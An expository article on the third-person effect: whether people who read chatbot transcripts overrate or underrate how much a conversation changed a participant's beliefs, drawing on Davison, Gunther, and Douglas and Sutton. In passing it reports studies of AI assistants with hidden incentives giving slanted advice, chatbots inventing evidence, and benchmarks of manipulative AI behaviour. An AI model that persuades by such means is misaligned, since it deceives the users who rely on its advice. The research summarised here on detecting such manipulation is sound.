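# The third-person effect in observers' judgments of AI persuasion

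## What the third-person effect is, and what transcript readers are asked to judge

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think that persuasion influences others more than themselves, along with anything they do because of that belief. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described it in 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. Researchers have since found it for news, advertising, pornography, music and video games, according to a review by McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017), *Thinking About the Media*. The effect has become relevant to AI because researchers sometimes ask outside readers to judge from transcripts whether a chatbot manipulates people. Those readers are judging influence on somebody else, which is the kind of judgment Davison wrote about.

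In a hypothetical case, a woman talks with a chatbot about whether her city should close its centre to cars. On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates her agreement with the closure at 40 before the conversation and 55 afterwards. When a researcher asks what she thought of the conversation, she says the arguments were good. Another person reads the transcript and says the chatbot manipulated her.

The woman is the participant and the reader is the observer. Her measured belief change is her later rating minus her earlier one, which is 15 points. A careful experiment would have a control group that talked with the chatbot about something else. If ratings in that group rise by 3 points just from answering the question twice, then the conversation itself accounts for about 12 points in the average participant, and nobody can say exactly how many of this woman's 15 points came from the conversation.

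### Why researchers ask observers

Her approval of the argument does little to show whether she was persuaded fairly, even though it is her own mind that changed. Someone convinced by an argument will say it was good, whether it was sound or slanted, because finding it good is part of being convinced. Her approval is therefore nearly as likely after a slanted argument as after a sound one.

In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants took advice from an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive. They rated on 7-point scales whether the advice was accurate, well-rounded, helpful and biased toward a particular conclusion, and wrote down what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. The researchers then revealed the incentive and asked again how far participants trusted AI assistants. Favourable ratings from before the reveal are sincere, but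 the participants gave them without knowing about the incentive, which was the most important fact for judging the advice.

Participants may also misjudge whether their own attitudes changed. *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) cites several older experiments in which people underestimated how much their attitudes had changed.

The participant's account still has some value. She is best placed to know what the persuasion was like, and if her approval never counted, she could never show that it was honest. She also knows things that the transcript omits, such as which arguments she already half accepted before the conversation. The observer is more detached but lacks this knowledge. Whether detachment makes observers more accurate is an empirical question, and the third-person effect is a reason to doubt that it always does.

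### Davison's hypothesis

Davison started from anecdotes, and *Behavioral Consequences of the Third-Person Effect on Turkish Voters* (İz, 2008) retells the best known. During the Second World War, the Japanese aimed leaflets at a US service unit of Black soldiers under white officers on Iwo Jima. The leaflets told the soldiers that this was not their war and urged them to desert. There is no evidence that the soldiers paid any attention, but the army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison thought the leaflets had influenced the officers, who feared their effect on the men. Years later he asked West German journalists about newspaper editorials, and many thought editorials had little influence on people like themselves but a good deal on ordinary readers.

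He followed the anecdotes with four informal surveys of between 25 and 35 people each. One asked how much a campaign theme had swayed the respondent's own vote for governor of New York, and how much it had swayed other New Yorkers. Another asked whether television advertising had influenced the respondent as a child, and whether it had influenced other children. The other two asked about the influence of early presidential primary results and of campaign messages in a presidential election. In all four, respondents on average rated the influence on others as greater than the influence on themselves. The samples were tiny, and none of the surveys measured the messages' actual effects.

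Davison also drew on larger polls. *The Third Person Effect*, a blog post that excerpts his paper, reproduces an example from 1945. Nearly four in five Americans told the Opinion Research Corporation that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude toward Jews in the United States. Yet over half of respondents in one survey expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or for worse. These answers are compatible, because if a fifth of Americans really had changed their attitude, respondents who expected some change in others were right.

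The hypothesis makes two claims of different strength. The broad claim is that people "will tend to overestimate the influence that mass communications have" on others, which is a claim about error. The specific claim is that they will expect "a greater effect on others than on themselves", which is only a comparison. The surveys supported the comparison. Davison seems to have noticed the difference, since he went on to ask whether people might instead be underestimating the effects on themselves.

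The second half of the hypothesis is that people act on the influence they expect a message to have on others, so a message can have consequences even if it never persuaded its audience. Iwo Jima is the model case. The belief without the action is called the third-person perception. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. İz notes that Davison later conceded that "third-person perception" was the better label, while *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* uses "third-person effect" only for the behaviour.

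The perceptual half of the effect can occur without the behavioral half. İz gave 285 Turkish university students a story about a media discussion of the coming election, in which only two large parties had a chance of passing the threshold for seats in parliament. The students thought the story would influence others more than themselves, but the experiment did not support the prediction that this perception would change how they meant to vote. Most research on the behavioral half has looked at support for censorship instead, and has had more success finding an effect.

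The distinction matters in practice when observers judge transcripts. An observer who thinks the woman moved 25 points when she moved 15 has made an error of perception, but that error has no effect by itself. If the observer therefore labels the conversation manipulative, and a developer retrains the chatbot because of the label, the error affects the chatbot and its users.

### The standard measure and the size of the gap

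Researchers usually measure the perception with a pair of ratings. In a typical version, Douglas and Sutton had students read a text against gun control and then rate how much it would influence their own attitudes, their classmates' attitudes and those of the general public, each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("somewhat") to 7 ("very much"). The self-other gap is the rating for others minus the rating for oneself. A student who answers 3 for herself and 5 for her classmates has a gap of 2.

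Price and Tewksbury tested in 1996 whether the gap arises because people are asked to rate themselves and others side by side, which may prompt them to distinguish between the two. They asked some people only about themselves, some only about others and some about both. The estimates for self and for others were much the same whether people were asked about one or both.

Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) pooled 121 effect sizes from 32 published and unpublished studies and found an overall effect of r = .50, which means that whether a rating concerns oneself or others accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The effect was larger in samples of college students than in other samples. It was also larger in non-random samples, a category that would include paid annotators from an online panel.

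Sun, Pan and Shen (2008) analyzed a larger set of 372 effect sizes from 106 studies. Their main finding is that the gap depends on whether being influenced is a good thing. They measured the gap as d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. For messages that people would rather not be influenced by, such as violent or pornographic content, d was .86. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for others was higher than about four in five of the ratings for oneself. For messages of ambiguous desirability, d was .65. For desirable messages, d was −.17, but the confidence interval included zero, so the analysis could not establish that the gap reverses.

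Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that it does. They kept only the studies of advertising, arguing that an advertisement has one clear purpose, to persuade, whereas a respondent who reports a low "impact" from a prosocial rap song may just dislike rap. They also corrected three effect sizes entered with the wrong sign in the original database. Undesirable advertising then gave a gap of .83, close to the earlier figure. Desirable advertising gave −.47, a reversal known as the first-person effect, in which people say they are more influenced than others. The −.47 rests on only seven effect sizes. When the team reworked a separate meta-analysis of public service announcements, with 33 effect sizes, the reversal was only −.16, so the first-person effect is probably real but modest.

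The perception is also hard to dispel. In a 2004 experiment described by McLeod and colleagues, participants still showed it after researchers told them about its self-serving roots.

### Which rating is wrong

A gap this large, found this often, still doesn't prove that people exaggerate what persuasion does to others. Douglas and Sutton object that the usual study collects ratings of influence on oneself and on others without any objective measure of influence to compare them with, so nobody can tell which rating is wrong.

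Some arithmetic makes the point exact. Observer error is the observer's estimate of a participant's belief change minus the measured change. Participant error is the participant's own estimate minus the measured change. Each estimate is therefore the true change plus an error, and subtracting one from the other gives

self-other gap = (true change in others − true change in oneself) + (observer error − participant error).

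When the true change is the same for both, the first bracket is zero, and what remains is

self-other gap = observer error − participant error.

In an ordinary survey the first bracket can be hard to interpret, because one respondent makes both ratings, acting as participant for herself and as observer for everyone else, and other people may really be more persuadable than she is. But the members of a group cannot on average be less persuadable than that same group, so when their ratings imply that they are, researchers conclude that some of the ratings must be mistaken. For this reason, Douglas and Sutton asked an entire class of students about their own classmates, so that the raters and the "others" were the same people. Many surveys leave "others" undefined, which rules out this check. Kazun (2026) finds that respondents interpret the word differently, with some picturing the young, some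 the elderly, and some the residents of small towns.

With a transcript the first bracket disappears at once, since observer and participant are estimating the same woman's change. Suppose she thinks she moved 5 points and the observer thinks she moved 25. The gap is 20 points, and it stays at 20 whatever the truth is:

| Measured belief change | Observer error | Participant error |
|---|---|---|
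| 0 | +25 | +5 |
| 5 | +20 | 0 |
| 15 | +10 | −10 |
| 25 | 0 | −20 |
| 30 | −5 | −25 |

The error is entirely the observer's if the actual change is 5 points and entirely the participant's if it is 25. At 15, the woman's actual figure, they are off by the same amount. People tend to overlook the last row, where the observer has underestimated the change. The gap is just as large there because the participant has underestimated it more. So a positive self-other gap does not establish that observers overestimate the change.

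The identity also requires all the numbers to be on the same scale. Douglas and Sutton criticise earlier work on this point, because a person who marks "+2" on an item about how much an article changed her opinion has not said that she would move two points on the attitude item itself. The gap between ratings of self and others has a related weakness, even in studies that don't ask about accuracy. McLeod and colleagues point out that someone who answers 1 for herself and 3 for others gets the same score as someone who answers 5 and 7, although the first person thinks the message is nearly powerless and the second thinks it is overwhelming. More than three-quarters of the 73 studies in one survey of the field still subtracted one rating from the other. The few studies that compared ratings with measured change differ on where the error lies.

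### Amount, means and legitimacy

So far the observer has been estimating a number, but the observer in the opening case used the word "manipulated" instead. That word combines three judgments: how far the belief moved, whether the chatbot moved it by evidence, flattery, invented facts, repetition or fear, and whether that was a legitimate way to move it.

The answers about amount, means and legitimacy vary independently. A chatbot that shows a man the current timetable may lower his confidence that there is a train at nine from 95 to 0, and nobody would object. If it invents a study that convinces no one, the amount is zero, but most people would still call the attempt illegitimate. The means alone don't settle legitimacy either, since frightening somebody about a gas leak is fine when there is a gas leak. Only judgments of the amount can be compared with a measurement, the participant's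 own ratings. A transcript shows some of the means, but it may not reveal a hidden incentive or that a claim is false. To judge legitimacy, and so whether there was manipulation, observers have to apply a standard of their own.

Annotation projects differ in how far they separate these judgments. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, compared total manipulation scores from human annotators and an AI judge on 1,680 dialogues. The annotators used the scale so differently, with some giving scores from 0 to 120, that the researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same mean and spread. The rescaled scores correlated with the AI judge's at 0.459. Rescaling preserves each annotator's ranking of the dialogues but removes the overall level of their scores, which is where a general habit of overrating influence would appear. A single total also doesn't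 show whether an annotator who gave a high score saw a large effect, objectionable tactics or a breach of some norm.

Raters can still disagree when the questions are narrower. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 annotators from the online panel Prolific rated 300 transcripts in which one AI agent tried to influence another. In the first part of the task, they saw only the conversation and answered four yes/no questions about mechanisms. Two people who rated the same transcript agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. On the second part, raters agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14.

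Some of the disagreement between annotators and the project's automatic scorer came from how people read the question. One item asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted an offer made at any point in the conversation, while annotators didn't count offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. Annotators confirmed 38% of the scorer's positive answers on that item, compared with 77% for attempted persuasion. If readers can differ this much over whether an offer took place, a one-word verdict on manipulation will hide much larger differences in interpretation.

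The third-person effect, as researchers have measured it, concerns how much people are influenced. It gives no direct evidence that observers misread tactics or hold the wrong standard of legitimacy, though overestimating the amount of influence could affect both judgments. What the effect implies for transcript readers depends on which row of the table they are usually in, and there are three views on this. The first is that observers overrate influence on others, so they will see manipulation in conversations that barely moved anyone. The second is that observers are about right and the persuaded underrate their own change, which would make a participant's "I was hardly affected" less reliable than the observer's judgment. The third is that observers underrate the pressure a conversation puts on the participant, so they will judge some harmful exchanges to be harmless.

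## The view that observers overrate influence on others

Davison's broad claim was that people overestimate how much mass communication influences others. If he was right, the observer in the opening case who thinks the woman moved 25 points is wrong, and her own estimate of 5 is closer to the truth. There are plausible reasons why people would exaggerate in this way. Two experiments from the early 1990s compared people's estimates with a measured change and found that people did overestimate the effect on others.

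### Why people might exaggerate

Being easy to persuade is unflattering. Douglas, Sutton and Stathi (2010), in *Why I am less persuaded than you*, asked 100 psychology students how people who fall for advertising differ from people who are immune to it. The students most often described people who fall for it as vulnerable, uncritical, weak-minded and impressionable, and people who are immune as strong-minded, independent, intelligent and critical. Admitting that an advertisement worked therefore means admitting to weak-mindedness, which gives people a motive to say that it works only on others.

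In the main experiment, 132 students from other subjects rated either themselves or their fellow undergraduates on these traits and on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Everyone then looked at six advertisements that relied on features such as celebrities and attractive models and had no text except the product's name. On the usual 7-point scale, influence ratings averaged 1.53 among students who rated themselves and 3.03 among those who rated others. The less students thought a person enjoyed thinking, the more influence they expected the advertisements to have on that person. The traits that students ascribed to themselves and to others helped explain the gap.

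Self-enhancement explains participant error better than observer error. The wish to seem strong-minded explains why people would give themselves a rating of 1.53, close to the bottom of the scale. But it raises their estimate for others only if they also disparage others to feel better by comparison. Douglas and colleagues mention that possibility, along with an explanation that doesn't require vanity, which is that people can remember resisting advertisements but have no such memories of anyone else's resistance.

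People also seem to use a cruder theory of persuasion for others than for themselves. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland modelled the two judgments separately in *Behind the third-person effect*. Estimates of effects on others followed what communication researchers call the "magic bullet" model, in which more exposure leads to a greater effect, while estimates of effects on oneself followed a more complex model, in which a message's effect depends on other conditions.

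An observer who judges influence by exposure could overestimate it. The transcript contains every argument the chatbot made, but much less of what might have weakened their effect, such as the participant's private doubts or partial attention. The observer will therefore think a long conversation full of confident arguments was very persuasive, even if the participant dismissed most of them. More exposure often does mean more persuasion. Judging by exposure produces overestimates only if people also overestimate the effect of each bit of exposure.

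Shah, Faber and Youn (1999), in *Susceptibility and Severity*, summarise a related explanation by the communication researcher Albert Gunther, in which observers underestimate how well other people notice that a message is trying to persuade them, but believe that they notice it themselves. The woman in the opening case may have realised early on that the chatbot was arguing for one side and discounted what it told her. If so, an observer who notices the slant but assumes that she missed it will overestimate how much her views changed.

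Some of the exaggeration may come from a low opinion of people in general. Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, asked married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad things they had done together, and to predict how the others would divide it. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, reports that spouses overestimated how far their partners would claim credit for successes, such as resolving a quarrel, and deny blame for mishaps, such as breaking something in the house. These predictions were clearly wrong, because they could be checked against the partners' actual answers. However, they were predictions about selfishness rather than about being persuaded.

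Other experiments in Pronin's review come closer to measuring influence. An offer of money did not affect whether students planned to give blood, yet they assumed it would sway their peers. Students also wrongly expected their peers' opinions of a campus ban on beer kegs to depend on whether the ban would affect those peers' social lives. These findings are better evidence of exaggeration than a self-other gap is, because people expected an effect on the group when there was none. But money and self-interest are different from argument, and a person who overrates the effect of a payment may still judge the influence of a conversation well.

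Pronin also reports that people see more bias in others the more they disagree with them, because they take their own view to be the objective one. An observer who reads the transcript and wants to keep cars in the city centre may therefore find it hard to believe that the woman changed her mind for good reasons, and may put the change down to the chatbot's tricks. Pronin lists as an open question when people mainly deny their own bias and when they mainly exaggerate other people's.

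### Gunther's police chief and the advertising study

In a 1991 experiment described by Douglas and Sutton, Gunther compared people's estimates of influence with a measured change in attitude. One group read a negative newspaper article about an American police chief, and a control group did not. Participants rated their attitude to the chief on a 19-point scale from −9 (negative) to +9 (positive). Gunther took the difference between the two groups' scores as the measured change.

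He also asked participants how much the article had changed, or would change, their own opinion and the opinions of others. They answered on a second 19-point scale, whose midpoint meant no change. Their estimates for themselves were closer to the measured difference than their estimates for others.

If the two scales are comparable, this result implies a minimum size for the error. People gave higher estimates for others than for themselves, so if the self-estimate is closer to the truth, the true change is below the midpoint between the two, and the estimate for others is too high by more than half the gap. In the opening case, the estimates are 5 and 25, and the midpoint is 15. If the woman's estimate of 5 is closer to the truth, the observer has overestimated by more than 10 points. Her own estimate could still be too high, or too low by less than 10 points.

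Gunther and Esther Thorson reached the same conclusion about commercials in 1992. Participants rated brands on seven-point scales such as "good" to "bad". They also used a seven-point scale, from "more negative" to "more positive" with "no change" in the middle, to estimate how much the commercials affected their own and other people's opinions of the brand. Their estimates for themselves were again closer to the measured change.

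Shah and colleagues also compared product advertisements with public service announcements. They report that people thought product advertisements influenced others more than themselves, but the gap was smaller for advertisements that aroused more positive emotion. For public service announcements, the ratings for self and others did not differ statistically. This fits the self-enhancement account, because taking good advice is not embarrassing. If observers of AI conversations behave the same way, they should exaggerate the influence of a chatbot that sells a dubious supplement more than that of a chatbot that encourages someone to see a doctor.

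Douglas and Sutton point out that the "others" in both experiments were broad groups, such as other university students, that the researchers had not properly sampled. Those groups may really have been more persuadable than the people in the experiments.

### The case that most persuasion does little

A different line of argument starts from the effects themselves. If persuasion seldom moves people far, then anyone who thinks it does is overestimating.

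The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is the best-known defender of this position. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) argues that people are equipped to guard against bad information because they check messages against what they already believe, trust sources according to how competent and well-meaning they seem, and critically evaluate what they are told. His later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, contends that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. According to an interviewer for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier's view is that people are, if anything, much too hard to influence.

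When a message has almost no effect on its audience, nearly all of the effect an observer estimates is error. A famous example is the unfounded story that millions of Americans panicked about a Martian invasion when they heard Orson Welles's radio drama *The War of the Worlds*. The leaflets on Iwo Jima may be another case.

Mercier's argument concerns average effects on large audiences, and a message that barely affects most people may still change a few people's beliefs substantially. The argument also can't establish in advance how much a conversation will persuade someone. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, accept that people are not gullible, but they found that talking to a chatbot shifted belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 to 14 points out of 100. An observer who assumed that the participants' beliefs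 had barely changed would have been wrong.

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, surveyed about 300 people in Britain and about 300 in the United States. Respondents rated how serious a problem misinformation is, including how much of a threat "fake news" poses to society. They also rated how confident they were that they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot misinformation. The strongest and most reliable predictor of alarm about misinformation was the third-person perception, particularly the belief that distant others, as opposed to friends and family, are vulnerable. The participant in a transcript is usually a stranger to the observer, and so would be one of these distant others.

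The surveys also tested other explanations, including hostility to new technology and sensitivity to threat, which might have been expected to matter for AI. The researchers measured hostility to technology with three items, including one about the fear that technology will make humans obsolete. Altay and Acerbi compare sensitivity to threat to a smoke detector. Missing a fire is worse than putting up with false alarms, so people may be inclined to take warnings seriously even when they are probably false. An observer watching for manipulation could reason the same way. But both factors predicted alarm only weakly and inconsistently. The weak result for technology may be partly due to the measure, because answers to the three items were not very consistent with one another.

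A second pair of surveys, about the same size, found that people who worried more about misinformation were more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about it. PsyPost's *Misinformation alarmism taps into the tendency to view other people as gullible* (2023) notes that people may not do online what they say they would in a survey, and that the surveys left out political affiliation, which could also be linked to worry. A larger limitation is that the surveys only correlate opinions with each other. Altay and Acerbi did not test whether the "others" could spot misinformation, so the surveys can't show that the worried respondents were wrong about them. To support that claim, they rely on other research, including a finding that worry about misinformation in a country is unrelated to how common misinformation is there.

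### What follows for censorship and for transcripts

Exaggerated estimates of influence matter because people act on them. In 1996, Shah and colleagues interviewed 194 adults at shopping malls in a large midwestern American city about advertising for cigarettes, beer, liquor, casinos and lotteries. Respondents thought that others were more susceptible to the advertising than they were themselves, and that its effects on others would be more severe. Both gaps were related to willingness to censor the advertising, although nobody had measured its actual effects.

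McLeod, Eveland and Nathanson (1997, quoted by Douglas and Sutton) argued that if the third-person perception comes from overestimating effects on others, then the desire for censorship that it causes "is built on a flawed foundation". This criticism doesn't apply if people are right about others and wrong only about themselves. Even if they do overestimate effects on others, there may be other grounds for restricting a message. A small effect on a very large audience can be worth preventing, and some people would object to cigarette advertising even if it had no effect on sales.

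By the same reasoning, if observers overrate influence when they read transcripts, they will call too many conversations manipulative. Suppose an observer reads a chatbot's emotional appeal and can't decide whether it went too far. She thinks it moved the participant 25 points, so she leans toward calling it manipulative. If she had known that the participant moved only 5 points, she might have judged the appeal clumsy but harmless.

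The bias would mostly distort verdicts in doubtful cases, where observers treat the apparent size of the effect as evidence that something improper happened. Verdicts based on how the chatbot persuaded someone, such as by citing an invented study, would not be affected. Researchers could check how much verdicts depend on the apparent size of the effect by asking observers to estimate separately how much the person's view changed.

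### The problem of unlike scales

Douglas and Sutton's objection about scales can be raised against the direct evidence for overestimation, because Gunther asked about attitudes and perceived change in two separate questions. Without knowing how many attitude points one step on the change question equals, nobody can tell which estimate was more accurate.

Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an article shifts attitudes by 3 points, and people report a change of 2 steps for themselves and 5 steps for others. The answer then varies with the value of a step:

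| Attitude points per step | Estimate for oneself, in points | Estimate for others, in points | Closer to the true 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Others |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | Others |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Oneself |
| 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | Oneself |

If a step is worth one point, people have overestimated the effect on others and estimated the effect on themselves fairly accurately. If it is worth 0.6 of a point, they are exactly right about others and have underestimated their own change by more than half. The conclusion in this example flips at about 0.86 of a point, so a modest mismatch between the scales would be enough to reverse it.

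The mismatch could also strengthen Gunther's case. A person could move up to 18 points on his attitude scale, but the change scale allowed only 9 steps in either direction. If people matched the ends of the two scales, each step would be worth two points, and the overestimate for others would be even larger than it looked. But a reader might instead mark a change of 5 to mean "quite a lot" and then move only 2 points on the attitude scale. Douglas and Sutton note that Gunther did not report how he labelled the ends of the change scale, which makes it harder to guess what people meant.

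The results of this method also conflict. Cohen and colleagues used a very similar procedure in 1988 and found the opposite, that the ratings for others were closer to the measured change. The results may differ because the two studies used different messages and people, or because the method can't reliably show which ratings are wrong.

The objection is weaker when a message has no effect. If attitudes did not change, any reported change in others is an overestimate, no matter how much change one step on the rating scale represents. Messages that fail are therefore the best test of this view. For this reason, the students who expected money to sway their peers provide stronger evidence than the police-chief experiment, even though nobody was trying to persuade the students. For messages that do have an effect, researchers need to measure actual and perceived change with the same attitude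 questions.

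## The view that observers are about right and the persuaded underrate themselves

Much like someone reading a transcript, a juror in a libel case knows what a newspaper printed about a man and has to judge how far it changed other people's opinion of him. Cohen, Mutz and colleagues (1988) studied this kind of judgment in an experiment with students, *Perceived impact of defamation*. Douglas and Sutton report that the students' estimates for other people were closer to the measured change in attitude than their estimates for themselves. Gunther found the opposite in his study involving a police chief.

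If the same holds in the opening case, the woman moved more than 15 points, the midpoint between the 5 she reports and the observer's estimate of 25. The observer's estimate would then be too high by less than 10 points, if at all.

However, Cohen and Gunther used nearly the same method, so the objections about different scales and poorly sampled "others" apply to both results, and neither shows which rating is wrong.

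### Measuring real and perceived change with the same questions

Douglas and Sutton avoided the problem of scales by calculating perceived change instead of asking people to estimate it. Their first study began with 80 psychology students at a New Zealand university, 65 of whom returned for a second session a week later.

In the first session the students rated six statements, such as "The government should restrict gun ownership", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The researchers scored the answers so that higher numbers meant a more favourable view of guns. The students then guessed how much their classmates would agree with each statement.

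In the second session they read an extract from a pro-gun website, which argued that restricting ownership is unfair and that guns are not a danger to society. They then answered the same six statements four times: as they felt now, as they had felt before reading, as their classmates would feel now, and as their classmates would have felt before reading. The average ratings were:

| | First session | "Before reading", recalled in the second session | Current, in the second session |
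|---|---|---|---|
| Own attitude | 2.67 | 3.04 | 3.11 |
| Classmates' attitude | 3.75 | 3.46 | 3.79 |

Three subtractions give the quantities of interest:

- measured belief change = current own attitude − own attitude in the first session
- change attributed to oneself = current own attitude − recalled own attitude
- change attributed to classmates = classmates' current attitude − classmates' recalled attitude

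All three quantities are in points on the same questionnaire. Because the students were rating their own class, the measured change is the correct value for the other two.

The measured change was 0.45 points, or 0.44 when calculated from the rounded averages in the table. Students estimated that their classmates had changed by 0.33 points and that they themselves had changed by 0.07.

Suppose a researcher had only the second session and trusted people's reports about themselves. She would take 0.07 as the true effect of the article. The estimate for classmates is almost five times as large, so she would charge observers with overrating the article's influence by 0.26 points. The ratings from the first session show that this charge is mistaken:

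participant error = 0.07 − 0.45 = −0.38

observer error = 0.33 − 0.45 = −0.12

self-other gap = −0.12 − (−0.38) = 0.26

The whole gap comes from participants underestimating the change more than observers did. Participants underestimated their own change by about five-sixths, a statistically significant error. Observers also underestimated it, but their error was small enough to be due to chance.

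The students were much worse at judging where their classmates stood. At the start they estimated the class average at 3.75, more than a point above the actual 2.67. Douglas and Sutton read this as ordinary self-flattery, since the students assumed that others held the less respectable opinion. So people can be badly wrong about where others started and still be roughly right about how far those others moved.

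### The fossil-fuel studies and a message people approve of

In the gun-control study, Douglas and Sutton wanted students to recall what they had thought a week earlier, but asked what they had thought "before reading the material". The first questionnaire may have got students thinking about guns, and their views may have shifted during the week. If so, the recalled figure of 3.04 could accurately reflect what they thought just before they read the article.

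In their second study, the researchers used a control group instead of the two sessions. They randomly assigned 87 students either to just answer questions about fossil fuels or to first read a text, "The myth of fossil fuel use and global warming", which argued that carbon dioxide is not a pollutant. They measured change as the difference between the two groups' current attitudes. As in the gun-control study, the students who had read the text also recalled their own earlier attitudes and estimated their classmates' attitudes before and after.

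The third study used a text with the opposite message, that burning fossil fuels damages the climate. The 92 participants were friends and relatives of psychology students. Douglas and Sutton expected people to be happy to admit that such a text had influenced them, and perhaps to exaggerate its influence, just as people exaggerate how generous they will be. The participants did report some change in themselves, but they still underestimated it and thought the text had influenced others more.

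| Message | Measured change | Attributed to others | Attributed to oneself | Observer error | Participant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| For fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.18 | +0.03 | −0.33 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.13 | −0.22 |

The participants' error is negative every time. The observers' error is smaller and changes sign, and it is not statistically significant in any of the three cases.

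Douglas and Sutton used the method again in 2008 to study conspiracy theories about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. One group of students rated how far they and their classmates agreed with several statements about her death. Another group, from the same student population, first read some popular conspiracy theories. They then rated how far they and others agreed with the statements now, and how far they recalled that they and others had agreed before. The students who had read the theories judged the change in others accurately but underestimated the change in themselves.

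### Why people miss their own change

The arithmetic of the method shows where the participants' error comes from. Perceived change is the current attitude minus the recalled one, and measured change is the current attitude minus the baseline. When one is subtracted from the other, the current attitude cancels out:

participant error = (current − recalled) − (current − baseline) = baseline − recalled

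People who remember their starting attitude correctly can report how much they changed without error, however large the change. In the gun-control study, participants recalled a starting attitude of 3.04 when they had reported 2.67, so their memory had moved most of the way to their current attitude of 3.11. If the woman in the opening case makes the same kind of mistake, she will remember her initial support for closing the city centre as about 50, when it was 40. Her support is now 55, so she will sincerely report a change of about 5 points when it actually rose by 15.

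Douglas and Sutton connect this with research going back to Bem and McConnell in 1970, in which people who had changed their minds recalled their old attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been. A plausible reason is that most people have no stored record of how strongly they agreed with a statement last week, so when asked, they work it out from what they think now. Pronin notes in *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others* that people have no direct access to the thoughts of their past selves, whether from a week or a decade ago.

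The students did the reverse for their classmates. They put their classmates' earlier attitude at 3.46, lower than the 3.75 they had guessed at the time, though this shift was only marginally significant. They seem to have assumed that a persuasive article must have changed people's minds, and to have lowered their estimate of the class's starting attitude to fit that assumption.

Memory explains why people underestimate how much their views changed, but they may also fail to recognise what caused the change. Pronin argues that people judge themselves by looking inward at their thoughts and motives, but judge others by their behaviour. Looking inward is a poor way to detect influence that leaves no trace in conscious thought.

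Pronin's example is an experiment with Californian voters that she published with Berger and Molouki in 2007. The voters decided how they would vote on a series of supposed ballot initiatives and tended to copy their party's position. Observers noticed this influence, but the voters didn't. When the voters examined their thoughts, they found reasons that concerned the initiatives themselves. The party's position had affected them indirectly, by changing how they understood the proposals. For instance, a voter who knew that Democrats supported a labour measure might see it as friendly to workers, and so have a good reason to vote for it, when it could equally have looked friendly to corporations.

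A conversation can work the same way. Suppose the chatbot describes closing the city centre as a way to make streets safe for children. The woman may come to see the closure as a safety measure and support it. This will feel to her like understanding the proposal better, and when somebody asks whether the chatbot influenced her, she will look for a moment when she gave in to it and find none.

Sincere effort doesn't seem to correct the error. Pronin describes another experiment, in which people compared a man and a woman for a job as police chief and judged whether being "streetwise" or formally educated mattered more. They favoured whichever quality the man had, and those who believed they had been most objective showed the most bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross report similar confidence in three surveys, where people rated themselves less subject to various biases than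 the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport.

The observers' judgments in the voting experiment were easier to get right, though, because the influence was real. Observers who infer influence from behaviour see a Democrat vote with the Democrats and conclude that the party swayed her. They would be wrong about a Democrat who had read the initiative carefully and happened to agree with her party. The habit that helps observers notice influence participants miss will also lead them to see influence where there was none. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to include voters who never learned their party's position.

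Vanity could also explain why participants underestimate how much they changed. If people denied being influenced only because it is embarrassing, they should readily admit to a change they are proud of. In the study of the message against fossil fuels, participants admitted to about three-fifths of the measured change, which was more than in the other studies but still an underestimate. Faulty memory would produce an underestimate whether or not the change was flattering. Douglas and Sutton suggest that people may also believe they already held the respectable view before they read the text. Vanity could contribute to that error too, by distorting their memory.

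### Predictions about other people's behaviour

A similar imbalance appears when people predict what they and others will do. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews experiments that compared such predictions with actual behaviour. In one, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil for charity. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy one, and 43% did. In a laboratory game where players could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% of participants said they would cooperate. They expected 64% of others to do so, and 61% did. In both cases, the predictions about others were too generous, but they were much more accurate than people's predictions about themselves.

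These are predictions of how many people will do something, but judging persuasion means estimating how much difference an influence makes. Another of Dunning's examples is closer to this. Students estimated how likely they and other students would be to help a research assistant pick up spilled jigsaw pieces if they were alone and if they were in a group of three. They put their own likelihood of helping at about 90% in both cases. They expected helping among other students to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group, a drop of 22 points. When the researchers staged the accident, helping fell from 50% to 23%, a drop of 27 points.

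The estimates for others were more than 20 points too high in both situations, but the estimated effect of the group was nearly right. Similarly, students in the gun-control study were wrong about their classmates' positions but roughly right about how much those positions changed. Dunning's explanation is that people understand fairly well how circumstances affect behaviour but exempt themselves, because they think their own actions result from their intentions.

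Observers sometimes overestimate effects on others. In a study of household budgeting, people thought that a service offering savings tips and monitoring would make almost no difference to whether they met their own goals, but would make others 17% more likely to meet theirs. The actual increase was about 11%. The estimate for others was closer, but it was too high by about half, so it was not strictly "about right".

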